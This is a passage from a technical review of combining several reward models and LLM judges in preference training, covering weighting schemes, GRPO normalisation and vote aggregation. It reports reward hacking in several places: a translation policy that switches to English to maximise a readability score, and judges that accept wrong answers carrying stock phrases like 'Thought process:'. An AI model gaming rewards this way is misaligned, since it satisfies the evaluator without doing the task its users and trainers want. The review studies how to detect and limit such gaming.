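Whether those weights are good depends on what the evaluators measure. Suppose two of them measure the same quality, which has variance 1, and make independent errors with variances 1 and 3. Weighting each evaluator by the inverse of its error variance, 3 to 1 here, gives the least noisy average, with an error variance of 0.75. Equal weights give an error variance of 1, and standardising, which weights the evaluators 1.41 to 1, gives 0.86. Standardising helps here because noise spreads out the noisier evaluator's scores, so they get less weight. But an evaluator's scores can also be widely spread because it clearly separates good responses from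 bad ones, and then standardising gives the better signal less weight.

If the evaluators measure different qualities, the weights set a trade-off between those qualities that can't be derived from the scores. Standardising the scores still imposes a trade-off, which changes whenever the policy's responses become more alike in one quality than in another.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Standardised scores still let a very high mark from one evaluator make up for a very low mark from another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform for Bradley–Terry rewards that limits this. They begin with what training should achieve. Let G be the event that response y is good for prompt x. An ideal policy would write what the starting model writes, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

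π(y | x, G) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y)

To control how strongly training favours good responses, they raise the last factor to the power 1/β. Now compare this with the exact solution to the standard reinforcement learning objective, which multiplies π_ref by exp(u/β) for a reward u. The two policies are the same if

u(x, y) = log P(G | x, y)

The last step is to define "good". Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response good if it would be preferred to some reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that has probability σ(r − r_ref), so the reward for training is

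u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Subtracting the reference score is essential, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero of their own.

The transformed reward rises one for one with the original far below the reference and levels off at zero far above it. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, then with β at 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't tell such responses apart reliably, so most of that factor of 10 would be noise.

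The reference should be a good response that the policy can match. If its score is too low, the reward levels off while responses are still poor. A score that is too high makes the curve almost straight, so the transform has little effect. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses.

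With several reward models, the goal becomes a response that is good in every respect. Assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the others. The probability of passing them all is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u(x, y) = Σ log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i,ref(x))

Adding transformed rewards therefore behaves like a logical "and". For example, a response that scores 3 above one reference and 3 below the other gets a lower total than a response that matches both.

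| Scores relative to the references | Raw sum | Transformed sum | Probability of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3 | 0 | −0.05 − 3.05 = −3.10 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The raw sums tie. After the transform, training with β at 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of about 5.5.

That is the right behaviour for helpfulness and harmlessness, since extra help shouldn't make up for a dangerous answer. It works less well for repeated measurements of one quality. If two equally noisy reward models both measure helpfulness and return +3 and −3, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the best simple estimate is their average of zero, which would make the two responses tied.

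Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transform in training, using people's comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality, then optimized a small PaLM 2 model against both, using reinforcement learning and best-of-K selection with up to 191 draws. A response won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. They attribute its advantage close to the starting model, where there is little reward hacking, to the "and" effect. Further away, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

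In runs on a single quality, policies trained on raw rewards increasingly formatted answers as lists and told users to consult a professional, and the transform reduced both tendencies. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and might share their biases, but in these single-quality runs a separate PaLM 2 judge also favoured the transform. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at zero did worse than the raw reward.

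Designers still have to set the trade-off by choosing the references. Raising the reference for one quality makes its reward level off later, so training targets that quality for longer. In the combined reinforcement learning runs, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile because summing the raw rewards had worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness.

### Four ways to choose weights

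The simplest way to choose the weights is by hand. For a programming task, Hu and colleagues gave a weight of 0.60 to passing every test, 0.30 to structural similarity to a reference solution, 0.25 to running without errors, 0.20 to speed, and 0.05 each to format, valid syntax and successful compilation. A component's influence depends on how much its score varies as well as on its weight. A pass-or-fail check that a fraction p of programs pass has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Before training, their smallest model's programs ran without errors on 61.4% of the test problems and passed every test on 1.75%. At those rates, the weighted spread is 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.12 for running and 0.60 × 0.13 = 0.08 for passing, so running without errors has more influence despite having less than half the weight. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, also notes that a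 component with a high variance can dominate even when the others have substantial weights.

Changing a weight by hand may also have little effect in training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference.

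Weights can instead come from human judgements. *METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) rescales existing evaluators' scores to run from 0 to 1, then looks for weights that make the weighted sum agree with people's ratings of the same texts. A program can calculate this agreement for any set of weights, but there are far too many sets to try them all. Bayesian optimization tries a few, fits a statistical model that estimates the agreement for untried sets and the uncertainty of each estimate, and then tries a set that looks either promising or informative.

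In *METAMETRICS-MT*, Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues (2024) ran 100 such steps on three years of human-rated translations. Only three of their nine metrics ended with a weight above zero: MetricX-23-XXL at 1.00, XCOMET-XL at 0.27 and COMET at 0.21. Two smaller versions of MetricX also agreed well with the human ratings but got zero weight, presumably because they added little to the largest version. On the 2024 benchmark for translation metrics, the combination scored 0.725, against 0.721 for the next best entry. A fitted weight also compensates for how widely an evaluator's scores are spread, so the weights don't rank the metrics by importance.

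Any fixed set of weights is a compromise between prompts, since safety should count for more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduce ArmoRM, a reward model that instead computes new weights for each prompt. They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a new final layer to predict ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network, trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, takes the model's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one.

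Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed that bias on to the total. So before adding the scores, they corrected each one:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

choosing λ_i to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference data set. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from. It did worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4) and much better on difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1). This comparison can't show what the gating contributed, because the objectives, the training data and the verbosity correction all changed too.

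The fourth method needs neither human ratings nor further training to set the weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses that received rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people's preferences, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two data sets. They therefore made each rule's weight proportional to exp(−H/τ), with τ set to 2. A rule that uses two ratings equally often then gets about 1.6 times the weight of one that uses five equally often.

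A rule with high entropy can still be reliable. For example, it could spread its ratings evenly from 1 to 5 and still put every response in the right order. Li and colleagues prove that a rule with maximum entropy would receive almost no weight in Bradley–Terry training, but their proof assumes that such a rule rates correct responses no higher than incorrect ones. The link between entropy and accuracy is an observation about ten safety rules and might not hold for other kinds of evaluators.

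For the methods that calculate their weights, the natural comparison is with equal weights on the same scores.

| Method | Benchmark | Equal weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics | RewardBench, accuracy | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| MetaMetrics | Question answering, rank correlation with people | 0.449 | 0.512 |
| MetaMetrics | WMT23 translation, average correlation with people | 0.824 | 0.819 |
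| Gating network like ArmoRM's, tested by Li and colleagues | RewardBench safety tasks, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | RewardBench safety tasks, accuracy | 85.5% | 88.5% |

Equal weights are hard to beat by much. MetaMetrics shows its clearest gain in question answering, where equal weights did worse than the best single metric (0.494) because poor metrics lowered the average. On translation, its fitted weights did slightly worse than equal ones. ENCORE's lead comes almost entirely from one of five safety tasks, on which its accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, its lead was larger (83.1% against 77.7%).

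These figures all come from benchmarks. None of the three projects trained a policy on its combined score, so the figures don't show how well the weights work once a policy starts to exploit the evaluators' errors.

### Normalising each evaluator inside a GRPO group

GRPO already divides rewards by a standard deviation, but it adds the evaluators' scores first. The division then scales every evaluator's contribution by the same number and leaves the imbalance between them as it was. MO-GRPO and GDPO reverse the order. They normalise each evaluator's scores within the group and add the results:

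A_i = Σ_j w_j · (s_ij − mean_j) / std_j

Here s_ij is evaluator j's score for the i-th response to a prompt. MO-GRPO sets every weight to 1. GDPO allows different weights and then normalises the totals again across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow with the number of evaluators. Without this second normalisation, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. In MO-GRPO, K uncorrelated evaluators each have a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, so the correlations of 0.007, 0.998 and 0.067 in the earlier example all become 0.58.

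The order of operations also affects which responses count as equal. Take a group of four and two pass-or-fail evaluators. (The advantages below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size.)

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Sum | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
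| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Summing first erases the difference between A and B. Separate normalisation keeps that difference and gives A more credit, because A is the only response that passed evaluator 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves more generally that responses with equal sums always get equal advantages from GRPO, but usually get different ones after separate normalisation.

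Liu and colleagues regard this loss of detail as GRPO's main fault. They note that in a group of two, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better response passes one more check than the other or two more. Separate normalisation gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, which seems a clear improvement. Its benefit is more debatable in the group of four. If the designers meant the two checks to count equally, A and B are equally good and should get the same advantage, as they do under GRPO. Separate normalisation gives more weight to success on the check that fewer responses pass, even when the only pass on that check is an evaluator's mistake.

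Small spreads in the scores make this worse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards in the group. The same concern applies to each evaluator when their scores are normalised separately. An evaluator that barely separates the responses then has as much influence as one that separates them sharply, whereas its tiny differences would hardly have mattered in a raw sum.

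Even so, fixing the scale can prevent spectacular failures. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more. Asked for easily readable Japanese, a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped writing Japanese and answered in English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. In translation into Chinese, the same base model gave these results, with GPT-4o-mini as the held-out evaluator:

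| Training of the Llama model | Output not in Chinese | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |

Two further tests show that separate normalisation in each group isn't the only solution. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO achieved with the same penalty. In the Japanese task, dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated in advance, also prevented the hacking. They conclude that the rewards need a reasonable scale. However, fixed values require a preliminary run and may not suit other kinds of text.

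Balancing conflicting rewards can also mean that training achieves almost nothing. In a third task, one reward came from a reward model that tended to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, a Llama model scored 5.28 on the first reward, up from 5.26, and stayed at 0.42 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter.

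Liu and colleagues report smaller gains, but on more tasks. They trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, correct formatting fell to 0%. On programming tasks with three rewards, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO and produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

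Their mathematics results need to be read next to the models' scores before training. These are for the AIME problems:

| Model | Accuracy before | After GRPO | After GDPO | Overlong before | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

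No model became more accurate than it was before training. The length reward reduced accuracy, though generally by less with GDPO than with GRPO. On the easier benchmarks, the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

Other groups have had less success with GDPO. In Hu and colleagues' programming experiments, its average score over four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. Their own method, CorrGRPO, scored higher than both at every size, and beat GRPO by 4.2 points at 7 billion. CorrGRPO keeps the hand-set weighted sum and divides by a figure based on the correlations between the rewards. This changes the size of the update each prompt produces but not the evaluators' relative influence within a group, so uneven influence was probably not what limited GRPO's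 performance on this task.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a record of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, lists four attempts at GDPO variants, none of which beat a simpler baseline. One crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four attempts are weak evidence against the method. The record attributes the first attempt's result, with five separately normalised rewards, to a diluted correctness signal, and recommends counting the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues' results support that advice. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 55.4% before training to 57.7%, though 12.3% of its answers were then too long.

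## Majority votes and votes weighted by reliability

Weighted sums need a common scale, and every way of producing one also sets weights. Voting avoids the scale altogether, because it uses only which of two responses each evaluator scored higher. For responses A and B, evaluator j casts the vote

v_j = +1 if s_j(A) > s_j(B), and −1 if s_j(A) < s_j(B)

The training label marks A as chosen if the total, Σ v_j, is positive and as rejected if it is negative. In the earlier example, the raw sum favoured B because evaluator 2 gave B 75 points and A 60, but A wins the vote two to one. Rescaling an evaluator's scores, even nonlinearly, doesn't change the vote as long as their order stays the same.

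A majority vote discards the size of each margin. Evaluator 2 would have cast the same vote whether it had given B a 61 or a 100, so a narrow lead that may be due to chance counts as much as a large one. Results from Zhao and colleagues, who developed CARE, suggest that discarding margins can make the combined preference less accurate. Their judges all rated pairs from −3 to 3, so the ratings already shared a scale. Averaging them matched the reference preferences more often than a majority vote did on all five preference data sets, by between 0.8 and 8.3 percentage points.

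When evaluators measure different qualities, a vote also trades those qualities off against each other, and does so crudely because it ignores how large each difference is. If three evaluators score correctness, brevity and politeness, an incorrect response that is slightly shorter and more polite beats a correct one by two votes to one, however serious its mistake.

### What a majority adds

Suppose three evaluators measure the same quality, each is right on 70% of pairs, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

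0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If five evaluators are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 83.7%. Voting helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose all five are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, perhaps those in which the worse response sounds more confident, and each is right on 87.5% of the rest, independently of the others. Each evaluator is still right on 70% of all pairs, but the majority vote is right less often than before.

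| Label from | Independent errors | Shared weakness on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Majority of very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

Results from tests against human labels look more like the right-hand column. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares language-model judges with people's preferences between chatbot responses that contain adverts, where the possible answers are A, B and a tie. The majority vote of eight judges matched people's answers on 47.9% of items with labelled adverts and 50.4% of items with unlabelled ones. The best single judge scored 48.1% and 50.3%. A judge with only 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, scored 50.5% and 55.8%. In an earlier comparison, *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (2024), the best jury agreed with people more often than the best single judge did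 on one data set and less often on another.

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined the preferences of three judge models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and got better results than with a single 72-billion-parameter model. Their method also removes cycles in the combined preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

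A more direct test is whether voted labels make better training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had several strong language models judge preference pairs repeatedly, merged the verdicts within each model and then across models, and used the result to filter the pairs. A reward model trained with the filtered pairs scored only 0.1 points higher on average across reward-model benchmarks, which may be noise. When human annotators did the filtering instead, the gain was 2.3 points. The language-model judges probably had too little information about what people prefer, since adding similar human-labelled examples to their prompts improved the result by 0.9 points.

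### BalancedDPO

The most detailed experiment with majority labels inside DPO concerns image models. Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns text prompts into images, using votes from four automatic metrics. HPS and PickScore predict which image people would prefer, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the fourth metric scores aesthetic quality. For images x₁ and x₂, metric k votes s_k = 1 if it scores x₁ at least as high as x₂, and −1 otherwise. The label s is the sign of the four votes' sum, and the loss is

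L = −log σ(β · s · l)

where l is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of x₁, relative to the reference model, minus the same amount for x₂. If s is −1, the images swap roles and training favours x₂. Four voters can split two against two, and the rule is unclear about what happens then. The formula gives s = 0, which would drop the pair, while the accompanying text gives −1.

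An obvious alternative is to keep one DPO loss per metric and add them up:

L = −Σ w_k log σ(β · s_k · l)

Tamboli and colleagues object that when the losses are summed, metrics that disagree pull in opposite directions and cancel out. With equal weights and a three-to-one vote, the summed loss is lowest at σ(βl) = 0.75, so training stops once the model favours the first image by three to one. The majority loss keeps strengthening that preference, as it would if all four metrics had agreed. This is an advantage if the dissenting vote was noise, but the summed loss seems more sensible if that vote reflected a real flaw.

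They describe their experimental baselines as labels taken from summed scores, either raw or standardised. The table gives the share of prompts on which each trained model beat the original.

| Source of the labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices (DiffusionDPO, an earlier method) | 70.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
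| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Majority vote, fixed reference model | 63.0% | 60.9% | 47.1% | 53.9% |

Summing the raw scores gave a poor result because their scales differ. The aesthetic score has a standard deviation of 0.105 on the original model's images, against 0.046 for CLIP and about 0.01 for the other two, so it dominates the sum. Training on the aesthetic score alone gave a similarly low win rate on CLIP (26.9%).

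The last row doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because BalancedDPO also replaces the DPO reference model with the current model every 100 steps, which lets training move further from the starting model. Without those updates, the majority vote's four win rates averaged 56%, below DiffusionDPO's 59%. Updating the reference model but using a single metric's labels averaged 59%, while combining the updates with majority voting averaged 74%.

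All these win rates come from the four metrics that voted. No held-out evaluator or person judged the images, so the experiment can't show whether the model improved or learned to exploit errors that the metrics share. The average changes were also small; the aesthetic score, for instance, rose from 4.486 to 4.503.

### Unanimity and discarded pairs

A stricter rule keeps a pair only if every evaluator agrees. Three independent evaluators that are each right 70% of the time agree on 37% of pairs, and the label they agree on is right 92.7% of the time. This looks worthwhile when pairs are easy to collect.

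When the evaluators have the shared weakness, keeping only the pairs on which all three agree makes the labels less accurate. The three agree on 74% of pairs but are right on only 72.7% of those, compared with 76.6% for a plain majority vote over all pairs. The filter keeps every pair that all three get wrong and discards the contested pairs, on which the majority is right 87.5% of the time. Real panels seem to lie between these cases. Agreement raised accuracy for the nine judges that Kohli tested, but by far less than it would have if their errors were independent.

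Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people judge samples of the results from this kind of filter. Their reward models kept a pair if they agreed with its original label and flipped the label if they disagreed with it.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama model (8 billion parameters) | 69% | 57% |
| Older Gemma model (27 billion) | 72% | 61% |
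| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New model trained on human-guided labels | 78% | 79% |
| New model trained only on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Requiring the two older models to agree was no better than using the Gemma model alone. Both came from the same developer, so shared training data is a likely reason. Combining the new models helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the human labels used to build them.

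Requiring unanimity also discards a lot of data. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges labelled about 280,000 responses for a safety evaluation and were unanimous on about 22%. The loss is greater with many objectives. *STAGE* (2026) describes an attempt to build training pairs in which the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one on all 15 objectives. Sampling 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts yielded fewer than 2,000 usable examples. If each objective were an independent coin flip, the same response would win on all 15 in one pair out of 16,384.

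Pairs that survive a filter for evaluator agreement tend to be easy ones. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the objection that, if the evaluators measure different qualities, the filter also removes the pairs that could teach a policy how to trade one quality against another. A policy trained only on pairs in which one response is both more helpful and safer learns nothing about what to do when the two qualities conflict. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite filter, which keeps only prompts on which several models fail to reach a consensus, because such cases are often informative. Rubrics then guide the construction of the preference pairs.

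Some filters don't require all evaluators to agree. *MIRA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model using three rewards, for visual quality, geometry and motion. Within a group, a video can be the chosen example if it scores highest on at least two rewards and lowest on none. The rejected example must score lowest on at least two and highest on none. With the same training budget, the filtered pairs led to better videos than unfiltered pairs.

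*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that DPO training of language models improved when pairs whose labels disagreed with a reward model were removed, but that filtering by response quality and task type mattered more. Another option is to correct suspect labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examines the 10% of pairs whose labels had the least average support from a group of reward models. Most of those labels appeared to be wrong, and flipping them reduced the harm they did in training.

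### Weights from known reliability

A plain majority gives a poor evaluator the same say as a good one. Suppose we know the probability p_j that evaluator j is right, each response is equally likely to be better before the vote, and errors are independent. If evaluator j votes for A, that vote had probability p_j if A is better and 1 − p_j if B is better. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds in favour of A by p_j/(1 − p_j). A vote for B divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the product over all evaluators into a sum:

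log [P(A better | votes) / P(B better | votes)] = Σ v_j · log(p_j / (1 − p_j))

The best label is the sign of a weighted vote in which evaluator j, who is right with probability p_j, has weight log(p_j/(1 − p_j)). An evaluator that is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9 = 2.20, while one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 1.5 = 0.41. If the 90% evaluator votes for A and two 60% evaluators vote for B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81, and the probability that A is better is 80%. A plain majority would choose B. Over many pairs, the majority of these three evaluators is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than using the 90% evaluator alone. In the weighted vote, it takes six 60% evaluators to outvote the 90% one.

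An evaluator that guesses at random has a weight of zero. One that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because the opposite of its vote is informative. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) extends this to questions with m wrong answers, where the weight is log(m · p/(1 − p)). With nine wrong options, even an evaluator that is right 40% of the time has a positive weight (1.79).

The rule assumes that evaluators make their errors independently. Six copies of the same 60% evaluator provide no more evidence than one copy, yet their weights would add up to 2.43 and outvote the 90% evaluator. The formula also assumes that each pair has one right answer. If one evaluator measures brevity, its "reliability" is how often the shorter response is better overall, which may change with the prompt.

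### Estimating reliability without correct answers

Measuring p_j directly takes an answer key. Surprisingly, the votes alone can reveal it if the evaluators' errors are independent. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

m₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to 2m₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three evaluators give three such equations with three unknowns. Say that evaluator 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and that they agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand sides are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so evaluator 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 60% of the time.

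The Dawid–Skene algorithm, published in 1979, extends this idea to any number of evaluators and gives each evaluator a separate error rate for each true answer. This is useful for a judge that favours whichever response comes first, since it is more accurate when the first response really is better. For pairs of responses, the algorithm works as follows.

1. For each pair i, guess the probability q_i that the first response is better. The share of evaluators that voted for it is a reasonable start.
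2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional answer key. Their average estimates how often the first response is better. For each evaluator, estimate how often it votes for the first response when that response is better, Σ q_i [j voted for the first] / Σ q_i, and do the same with 1 − q_i for pairs in which the second is better.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate every q_i. This is the log-odds vote again, with a separate weight for each of an evaluator's two possible votes.
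4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The final q_i gives the label. The votes fit equally well if every label is reversed and every accurate evaluator is treated as inaccurate. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that choosing the version that agrees with the majority can resolve this ambiguity. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports that learned weights of this kind beat equal votes in simulations with independent judges of unequal quality.

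Shared errors can make the method rate weak evaluators above a strong one. Suppose the two weak evaluators of the three share a bias and agree with each other on 90% of pairs, although each is still right on only 60%. Evaluator 1 still agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of 59% for evaluator 1 and 95% for each of the other two. The weighted vote would then follow the two weak evaluators, because a shared bias can't be distinguished from shared knowledge using the votes alone.

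### CARE and shared biases

Unlike Dawid–Skene, CARE allows for biases that judges share. The version described earlier, CARE-SVD, handles continuous scores. For votes and preferences, Zhao and colleagues developed CARE-Tensor, which gives each pair of responses two hidden yes-or-no properties. Q is whether the first response is really better, and C is whether a shared bias, such as a preference for length, is at work.

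CARE-Tensor first estimates which judges have direct links to each other. It then sorts the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once Q and C are fixed. As with the three evaluators above, it uses how the three groups' scores vary together to work out how each group typically scores under each of the four combinations of Q and C. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination for a particular pair, and adding the probabilities of the two combinations in which Q is true gives the probability that the first response is better.

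Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 judges, each with at most 14 billion parameters. Five of the data sets contain preferences, while CivilComments contains labels for whether a comment is toxic.

| Data set | Majority | Mean score | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
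| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on three data sets but scored 15 points lower on the two from PKU, where shared biases may have skewed its results, as in the example. CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six data sets, while CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three. Reweighting also recovered little for Kohli's nine judges, and CARE did no better than a plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's small audit of reward models.

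Language-model judges sometimes accept an answer because it contains a stock phrase that suggests careful reasoning. In a test close to reward hacking, Zhao and colleagues used wrong answers based on such phrases. With "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted 67.4% of the wrong answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. With "Solution", CARE-Tensor still accepted 37.1%, compared with 55.8% for the majority vote. These phrases were fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training would keep searching for phrases that still work, and none of the CARE experiments trained a policy.

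### Correction from a small set of human labels

Human labels can break the deadlock, and it may not take many. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, compare a metric's preferences with people's on a shared sample and record how often it gives each verdict for each true answer. They then correct its verdicts on a much larger set. Suppose a metric votes for system A's response 80% of the time when that response is better, and 40% of the time when B's is better. If A's true win rate is w, the metric will report

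0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

A reported win rate of 60% therefore means a true rate of 50%, and A's apparent lead comes entirely from the metric's bias. The same error rates can also be used to correct single labels. If A and B are equally good overall, a vote for A is right 67% of the time and a vote for B is right 75%.

Deriu and colleagues used this to compare chatbots, summarisers and translation systems. Their full method also accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. It needed about half the usual number of human ratings and reached the same conclusion as a fully human evaluation in 95% of cases. But it assumes that a metric's errors depend only on which response is better, not on the difficulty or style of the text. Training a policy can break this assumption. Error rates measured on the starting model's responses may no longer hold once training has shifted the policy toward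 responses the metric overrates.

Small samples also leave the weights uncertain. If an evaluator is right on 70 of 100 labelled pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 61% to 79%, which gives a log-odds weight between 0.45 and 1.32. Reliability may also vary between prompts. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) presents models that predict each judge's reliability on a given text, so that the jury and its weights can change from text to text.

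Human labels may be more useful for interpreting a judge's internal layers than for weighting its votes. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a probe with 41 parameters that predicts preferences from those layers. With 256 human labels, the probe was more accurate than a majority vote over five verdicts from the same judge. Its labels also worked better for DPO when tested on held-out pairs with trusted labels. The probe had almost no accuracy advantage when the judge's verdicts had no bias to correct.

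The Skywork experiments show the largest effect on training data. After eight rounds of data collection, a reward model trained on uncurated pairs averaged 72.2 on the benchmarks. Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance, raised this to 74.2, and human-guided filtering raised it to 79.0. Flipping the labels on the rejected pairs and putting them back added 4.0 points with human guidance but 0.3 without it. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those with detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools improved it by 3.2.

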